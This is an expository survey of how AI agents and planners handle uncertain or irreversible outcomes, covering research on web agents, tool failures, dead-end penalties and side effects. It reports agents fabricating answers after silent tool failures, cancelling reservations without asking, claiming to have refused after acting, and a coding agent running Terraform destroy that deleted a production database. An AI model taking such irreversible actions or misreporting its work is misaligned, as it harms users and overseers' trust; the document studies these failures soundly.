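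Once the originals are gone, the agent can restore files from a backup or generate some of them again, but it cannot recover a file that has no other copy. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a program can always roll back what an agent has read and concluded by cutting off the latest text, but it can only sometimes roll back changes to the outside world. Cutting off the text here would remove the agent's record of deleting the files without restoring them.

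### Full plans and single steps

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two designs using three language models. In one task, the agent looks for a coin in a nine-room building without being told how the rooms connect. Some agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned when a move was rejected. Others planned only with connections they had observed.

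Both kinds of agent solved a similar share of the problems, but those with full plans made many more failed attempts. Full plans saved few calls to the language model unless the agents also received statistics, such as that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time. Agents with full plans and these statistics needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents, which never received the statistics.

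In one version, which resembles FF-Replan, the language model writes its guesses into a classical planning problem and a variant of the FF planner solves it. A classical problem can't express that a connection exists 86% of the time, so each connection is either on the map or not. The models relied more on likely connections than on unlikely ones, but Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treated the statistics almost as facts.

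The parallel is incomplete because the moves in this task are deterministic. The agent is unsure of the map, like a robot that plans as if it were in its most likely position. Relying on the statistics may have been sensible, since they were accurate and a wrong guess led only to a rejected move. To show that the agents ignore risk, a test would have to give some wrong guesses much worse consequences than others.

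### Predicting results in text

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early agent that simulates actions before choosing one. For each candidate action, a language model describes how the web page would change. A model then scores the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages the scores over several simulations and takes the action with the highest average.

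With GPT-4o making the predictions, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on 233 tasks on copies of websites, and from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks on live ones. An agent that tried actions for real and then reset the site reached 26.2% on the copies, but nobody can reset a live website after placing an order. WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead, because longer simulations tended to include useful actions that the predicted page did not offer.

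When an agent averages ratings over several predicted results, an unwanted result lowers the action's score. But the lowest rating is "incorrect", so an accidental purchase lowers the average no more than a useless click does. The tests measured completed tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether simulation prevents serious mistakes.

An agent may also fail to use good predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), nine models could try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. The four tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes to marked places. The average success rate fell for six models, rose by one or two percentage points for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all cases, and its success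 rate fell from 35% to 27%.

The simulator was accurate, so bad predictions cannot explain these results. Qian and colleagues found that agents often simulated only one future, used the simulator to confirm an earlier guess, or trusted their own reasoning over its output. Requiring them to simulate before acting lowered success further. Newer models may do better, but the test shows that an agent that can simulate an outcome may still ignore it.

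Sampling a language model several times also mixes randomness in the environment with variation in the model's answers to the same question, two kinds of chance that *PlanU* (2025) distinguishes. If the copy fails in one of ten predictions, that might reflect a real 10% risk or just variation in the model's answers.

### When tools fail

Several recent tests deliberately make an agent's tools fail. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects each tool call with probability 0.1 or 0.3, and even the lower rate noticeably reduced performance. *Bench2Robust* (2026) tested seven models, and failures lowered the score in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

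An agent can score lower without having planned badly, since even a perfect agent does worse if no working tool is left. Random rejections should be easier to handle. If one call in ten fails, a task that needs ten successful calls takes 11.1 attempts on average, so an agent with a few steps to spare should score only slightly lower. *Bench2Robust* therefore distinguishes cases where the agent can retry from those where it has to switch tools or give up.

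Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, looked at what agents do after a failure. They ran four models on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, totaling 2,100 runs with faults. The share of correct answers ranged from 19% for the weakest model to 68% for the strongest. The table shows results for four of the faults, averaged over the models.

| Fault | Correct answer | False or unsupported answer | No answer, or reports a problem |
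|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data is missing, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The data is corrupted | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| The tool times out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| The system denies permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Silent failures led to the most false answers. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. When data was missing or corrupted, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. These faults persisted, so repeating the call more often would not have helped, and the agent needed another way to check the data.

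Here the agent makes its mistake after the outcome has occurred, when it treats an incomplete result as the complete one it expected. Telling the agents not to invent data reduced false answers overall, but not when data was silently missing. When the agents could not reason in writing before using a result, the share of false answers rose from 17% to 26%.

A second, stronger model that supervised the agents cut false answers from 17% to 11%. When data was silently missing, it cut them only from 38% to 32%. The supervisor stepped in only after an error had appeared, and when it checked the final answer, it accepted totals that matched the incomplete data.

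Training may explain part of the weakness. *PALADIN* (2025) points out that language models are seldom trained on systematic tool failures, and trains them on more than 50,000 examples of failure and recovery.

### Do agents hesitate before an irreversible action?

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sign of trouble stops an agent in time. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The cancellation is final. Sometimes two reservations match the name, and the researchers varied how the search reveals the second. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking. The researchers tested the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, in October 2026.

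| What the search returns | Earlier agents (up to 36) | Newest models (3) |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

An agent that planned only on the record in view would go ahead equally often in every row. The earlier agents did so when they read that other records might match, but they became more careful when they saw a count or a second record. The newest models, by contrast, opened the second record whenever the search count showed one, and then did not cancel anything. They did go ahead when nothing suggested a second record.

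Most of the earlier agents could report the count when the researchers asked about it separately, yet most of those still acted in at least a quarter of the runs where they had seen it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in simple grid worlds, where models often represented the facts and the values of actions more reliably than they acted on them. These results support the view that models have information about the alternatives but sometimes fail to use it.

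The gap can also close when a model reasons more. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the model went from opening the second record in under 10% of runs to opening it in over 90%. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5% of runs with two records, but still acted in almost all runs with only one.

The test is about which record the user means, not about an action with random results, so an agent that stops when it sees two reservations might still ignore a 1% chance that a command will fail. Agents can also misreport what they did. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, describes some that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

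### Asking how an action could be wrong

If a model already knows the alternatives, a program can ask for them before each risky step. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, do this with a method called BlackSwan. Before any action that would change something, it follows these steps:

1. The model predicts what the action will accomplish.
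2. It lists specific ways in which that prediction could be wrong.
3. It tests each suspicion using what it has already seen and further actions that only read data.
4. If the evidence confirms a suspicion, the agent withholds the action and writes a new one. Otherwise it goes ahead.

An agent splitting a dinner bill might check the amount and the guest list but still charge someone who sent a message to cancel. BlackSwan would have the agent look for reasons the guest list could be wrong.

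The main test used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 457 functions. On its 417 hardest tasks, the same language model had a success rate of 58.4% with ReAct and 84.7% with BlackSwan. A rival method that looks for evidence in favor of an action reached 63.5%. The model could evidently identify many of its own mistakes, but ReAct did not prompt it to check for them.

In the file migration, BlackSwan could raise the suspicion that the copy is incomplete, compare the folders and find the missing files before the deletion. Some suspicions cannot be tested in advance because they depend on what happens when the agent acts. Oh and colleagues mark these as "deferred", and a deferred suspicion does not stop the action. A robot using the method on the sidewalk could identify the risk of sliding, find no way to test it and drive fast anyway. The method attaches no probabilities or costs to suspicions,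 so a deferred risk has no effect on the choice, however serious it is.

### Branches and models for a solver

An agent that writes code can prepare for a failure by adding a condition, such as "delete the originals only if the folders match". This turns a fixed list of steps into a plan with two branches. The agent doesn't need probabilities to do this, but it must anticipate the failure when it writes the plan.

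A language model can also describe the uncertainty to a separate planning program. Huang and colleagues found only a few systems in which a language model writes the planning model and the planner handles uncertainty. One is *Tru-POMDP* (2025), in which the language model proposes several hypotheses about where unseen objects are and what the user wants. A planner then searches over beliefs about those hypotheses. Another system, LLM-DP, plans over several sampled versions of the world.

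The planner can consider only the possibilities it is given, and wrong probabilities can lead to a bad plan. In the file migration, comparing the folders costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000 if there has been a silent failure, so it is worthwhile when the risk of such a failure is above about 1 in 1,000. The real risk is 1 in 100, but if the language model gives the planner a figure of 1 in 10,000, even a perfect planner will skip the comparison.

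### A deleted database

A real incident counts as an ignored outcome only if there is evidence of what the agent expected. An agent that knowingly works around a restriction doesn't qualify. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a first-hand account by the engineer Alexey Grigorev on the blog alexeyondata, describes a more relevant case from February 2026.

Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. That file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing website and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then gave the agent an archive containing the old state file, intending it as a reference.

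The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed a course platform's live system. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because Terraform had created the resources, so deleting them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This would have been right if the state file had listed only the duplicates, but the command deleted the platform's database, network and automatic backups.

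The command did what it always does, so the agent misjudged the situation rather than a random result. Terraform can list planned changes before making them, and that list would have included the database. Grigorev found the agent's reasoning logical at the time and did not stop it. Earlier, the agent had advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform, which would have limited the damage, but Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month.

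Observing the result of the deletion could not bring the data back. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, tests every day that one can be restored, and runs every destructive command himself.

### When undo is available

Such safeguards make it less important for an agent to foresee everything. If the file migration agent moved the originals to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, recovering from a silent copy failure would take a few extra steps. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend making a full plan based on reliable assumptions when a failed action is easy to reverse, such as a wrong click on a familiar website. For tasks such as running a laboratory procedure, they recommend planning only from what the agent has observed.

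Like replanning, undo is useful only if someone notices the mistake in time. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test on 13 earlier agents, this time with a reversible action and a tool for restoring records. Agents that had held back now acted more often. Twelve agents acted after seeing a count of two, and 11 of them told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs. A user who doesn't know about a second reservation has no reason to check whether the agent canceled the right one.

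## Would considering every outcome prevent harm?

Suppose the sidewalk robot slides into the street and knocks over a parked bicycle. A bystander would see the same accident in all four cases below, but planning with every outcome would help in only one.

| Case | What the full model contains | Would planning with the full model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped outcome | The slide and the cost of the damage, but the robot planned with a reduced model that omits the slide | Yes |
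| Accepted risk | The slide and the cost of the damage, and the robot planned with both | No |
| Missing cost | The slide and the fallen bicycle, but no cost for knocking it over | No |
| Missing effect | No bicycles | No |

An investigator could tell the cases apart by running the planner again with the full model. If the plan changes, a dropped outcome was the cause. If the plan stays the same, the investigator can check the cost the model assigns to a fallen bicycle. A positive cost points to an accepted risk, and a cost of zero points to a missing cost. If the model cannot describe a fallen bicycle, the effect is missing.

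Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that using the full model can always reduce the side effects they study, which are stops to replan in unsafe places, but defeats the purpose of a reduced model. Even the full model does not prevent every slide into the street. If the robot can get back easily, high speed is still the best choice, and the slide that the reduced model left out becomes an accepted risk.

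### The price of a dead end

Kolobov and colleagues tested their finite penalty for dead ends on 21 benchmark problems. In all of them, a penalty of 500 was high enough that the policy with the lowest expected cost also had the highest possible chance of success.

In another problem, the same penalty of 500 can lead the planner to accept the risk of a dead end. Suppose a route costs 20 and leads to a dead end with probability 0.01. The risk adds about 0.01 × 500 = 5, for a total of about 25. A detour with no risk costs 26, so the planner chooses the risky route, even though its model includes the dead end with the correct probability. A robot that makes 1,000 such trips will fail about ten times.

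Whether this is a mistake depends on what the 500 stands for. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone flying to a concert in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time, while a much cheaper regular flight has a connection that the traveler may miss. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight is the sensible choice. If the dead end is a serious injury, the planner calculates the same way, but 500 is the wrong value for that outcome.

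In general, a planner accepts a detour that adds d to the cost and avoids a risk of probability p only if the penalty is above d/p. This threshold is 600 in the example, and 6,000 if the risk is one in a thousand. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold above which the planner always chooses one of the safest policies. But Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that no single penalty is high enough for all problems.

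Below the threshold, the chance of success may depend on how the planner breaks ties. With a penalty of 4, for example, an action that costs 3 and always reaches the goal has the same expected cost as one that costs 1 and fails half the time (1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3).

Kolobov and colleagues have no principled method for choosing the penalty, though they say a good value is usually easy to guess. Setting it very high takes little extra computation. Raising it from 500 to 500 million changed solving times by a factor of 1.5 at most, because their planner recognized most dead ends immediately.

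### Putting success first

An infinite penalty avoids the need to choose a number, but it can't rank routes that all carry some risk. Kolobov and colleagues solved this by ranking routes by their probability of success and using cost only to break ties, but this took at least ten times as long to compute as a finite penalty. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) reports speed-ups of up to about tenfold over earlier methods.

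The two papers differ in how they choose between policies that are equally likely to succeed. According to Roche and colleagues, the method of Trevizan and colleagues counts the cost of all runs, while the older approach counts only successful ones. Suppose two policies both succeed 90% of the time. The first costs 10 when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, and the second costs 12 when it succeeds and 5 when it fails. The older approach picks the first because its successful runs cost 10 rather than 12. Counting all runs favors the second because its average cost is 11.3 rather than 19.

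Both methods can choose a plan that has a much higher cost but is only slightly safer. Freire and Delgado describe a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can swim, with some risk of being swept away, or walk 10,000 meters upstream to a bridge. Walking part of the way before swimming also reduces the risk. A planner that puts success first always goes to the bridge, however small the remaining risk of swimming. It would choose a policy that costs 1,000 and succeeds 90% of the time over one that costs 1 and succeeds 89% of the time. Freire and Delgado prove that there is no limit to how much extra cost such a planner can accept for a small gain in the probability of success.

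One proposal gives each run a score between 0 and 1 that falls as its cost rises, plus a bonus K for reaching the goal. If K is above 1, any successful run scores higher than any failed one. A policy can beat a more reliable one only if its success probability, divided by that of the more reliable policy, is above K/(K + 1). With K = 99, the planner never gives up more than 1% of its chance of success, however much cost it would save. However, the best action now depends on the cost already incurred, so the planner has to add a running total of cost to the state. Roche and colleagues also object that the user can't work out from K how likely the resulting policy is to succeed.

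### Setting a limit on risk

A user can instead set a minimum probability of success and ask for the policy with the lowest cost that meets it. The usual way to do this still needs a penalty to keep the expected cost finite, and Roche and colleagues show that the penalty can distort the choice. In their example, a safe route always costs 20. A risky route succeeds with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10, the risky route's expected cost is

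$$0.4 \times 25 + 0.6 \times (5 + 10) = 19.$$

The planner chooses this route because its failures happen early, even though it is more dangerous and has a higher cost when it succeeds. Requiring a success probability of 0.3 would not rule it out. Raising the penalty for failure would rule it out, but a high penalty can make the user's required probability irrelevant. In one tireworld test with a penalty of 50, the planner's policy succeeded about 94% of the time, although the user had required only 15%.

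Roche and colleagues therefore minimize the average cost of successful runs alone, subject to the user's limit. In 16 test problems, this method reduced the cost by 10% to 50% on average, compared with the safest policy. But leaving failed runs out of the average can reward deliberate failure. Suppose a trip costs 10 on a clear road and 50 in traffic, with equal probability, and the robot can also drive into a ditch. If the user requires success only half the time, the planner will send the robot into the ditch whenever there is traffic, because this lowers the average cost of a successful trip from 30 to 10.

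The table applies the main rules to the earlier choice between a route with a 1% risk and a safe detour.

| Rule | Detour costs 6 more | Detour costs 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 500 | Risky route | Risky route |
| Penalty of 1,000 | Detour | Risky route |
| Infinite penalty, or success first | Detour | Detour |
| At least 98% success | Risky route | Risky route |
| At least 99.5% success | Coin toss | Coin toss |

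The coin toss meets the last limit exactly and at the lowest cost, because taking each route half the time succeeds 99.5% of the time. All of these rules count a robot stuck in a ditch the same as a robot that has hit a pedestrian, because they treat every dead end alike unless the user gives some of them a higher penalty or a separate limit.

### Harm that costs the planner nothing

A plan can cause harm even when its outcomes are certain. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) define a side effect as any state change that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. In their example, a robot truck driving to a factory leaks oil onto every square it crosses, and animals can't cross the oil. If the truck takes the direct route, a beaver can't reach a tree and some wood, and a raccoon can't reach a fountain.

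Every action here has one certain outcome, and the model includes the oil and its effect on the animals. But the goal includes only the factory, so nothing requires a planner to avoid the oil. Even a strong cyclic policy, which must prepare for every outcome, could take the direct route.

The remedy is to penalize the side effects. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if each blocked goal carries a penalty, it cleans the squares that matter most, leaving only one of the three goals out of reach. This requires someone to list what the animals may want. Klassen and colleagues also consider penalizing every changed fact, which needs no list but penalizes a moved chair as much as a broken vase unless someone assigns weights.

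### Harm missing from the model

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, widen the definition to any change in the real world that the goal did not prescribe, including changes that the model can't represent. They argue that learning planning models from data could make such harm either more or less likely.

People who write a model by hand usually write the goal along with it, and have to think about the part of the world they are describing. With a learned model, the person setting the goal may never consider that a robot could break a vase. They may not know that the model includes vases, or may misunderstand one of its terms, such as which objects count as "small". If the model wrongly treats the vase as unbreakable, they may see no need to protect it. Untrained users may also expect the planner to have common sense.

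On the other hand, a learned model may describe far more of the world than a person would write down. If it includes vases, a planner can detect that a plan would break one even if nobody mentioned vases. This works only if the model learns effects unrelated to the original task. The paper contains arguments but no experiments, so how these opposing influences balance in practice is an open question.

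In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider incomplete models inevitable. Their example is a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box across a room as quickly as possible, because its designers left the effect on rugs out of its model. They propose two remedies.

One option is for the robot to learn a penalty from human feedback or its own exploration, and then plan again. The user sets a *slack*, which is how much performance the robot may give up to avoid the damage. If the fastest route takes 20 units of time and the slack is 3, the robot may take a route around the rug that takes up to 23. The robot must be able to distinguish rug from bare floor, or it can't learn where the penalty applies.

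The other remedy is for a person to change the room, for example by moving the rug. The robot's model then needs no correction, and the change can prevent damage that no route would avoid, but the person has to predict where the robot will go. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit both methods to harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic. A robot that learns from feedback may have to dirty a rug before it learns to avoid rugs, so this method is unsuitable for preventing falls down a stairwell.

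Some harms depend on a series of actions. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose owner tolerates an occasional splash from a puddle but not frequent ones. The car's state doesn't record how often it has splashed anyone, so no penalty on a single action can express this preference. The method learns a small memory from labeled examples of past trips and limits how often each kind of harm may occur.

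### When a simpler model is safer

A full model is useful only if the planner can solve it in time. In the racetrack problem, a model that allowed for one exception did better than the full model when planning time was short. A robot with a car coming toward it may likewise be better off with a plan it can compute quickly.

Sometimes a planner can also calculate how much a simplification might worsen its results. *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) replaces a slow, accurate model of a robot's sensors with a simpler, faster one and computes a bound that, with high probability, limits the resulting loss. In 100 simulated scenarios for each model, the simpler one greatly reduced planning time, even including the time spent computing the bound. The bound measures loss relative to the original model, so it doesn't cover harms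 that both models leave out.

Unreliable probabilities are another reason to simplify. Suppose the sidewalk robot estimates its risk of sliding from ten test runs at each speed. The real probabilities are 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed, and the cost from the street is 50, so low speed is best. A planner that treats the estimates as exact will choose high speed about 42% of the time, usually because the robot didn't slide in any of the ten fast runs.

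A cruder model that assumes high speed always causes a slide and low speed never does would lead to the right choice every time. If the cost from the street were only 5, high speed would be best. The crude model would wrongly choose low speed, but this would add just 0.6 to the expected cost. The benefit depends on which outcomes the model keeps, because a model that kept only the most likely ones would always choose high speed. With 100 test runs at each speed, the estimates lead to the wrong choice less than 5% of the time, so the crude model has little advantage.

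Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found a similar pattern for how far ahead a planner should look. They vary a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so that a lower γ means a shorter horizon. If γ* is the factor that defines the real task, the loss from planning with γ instead is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

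$$\frac{\gamma^*-\gamma}{(1-\gamma^*)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. The left-hand term is the loss from being short-sighted, which shrinks as γ rises. The right-hand term is the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks with more data but grows with γ, because a longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from, including ones that look good only because of those errors.

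In tests on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, performance was best at an intermediate γ, and the best γ rose with the amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the number of possible policies appears to grow gradually with γ, which makes γ an effective way to control overfitting.

Shortening the horizon can also hide dangers, although it is different from dropping outcomes. A loss of 1,000 that is 50 steps away counts as about 605 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but about 5 when γ is 0.9.
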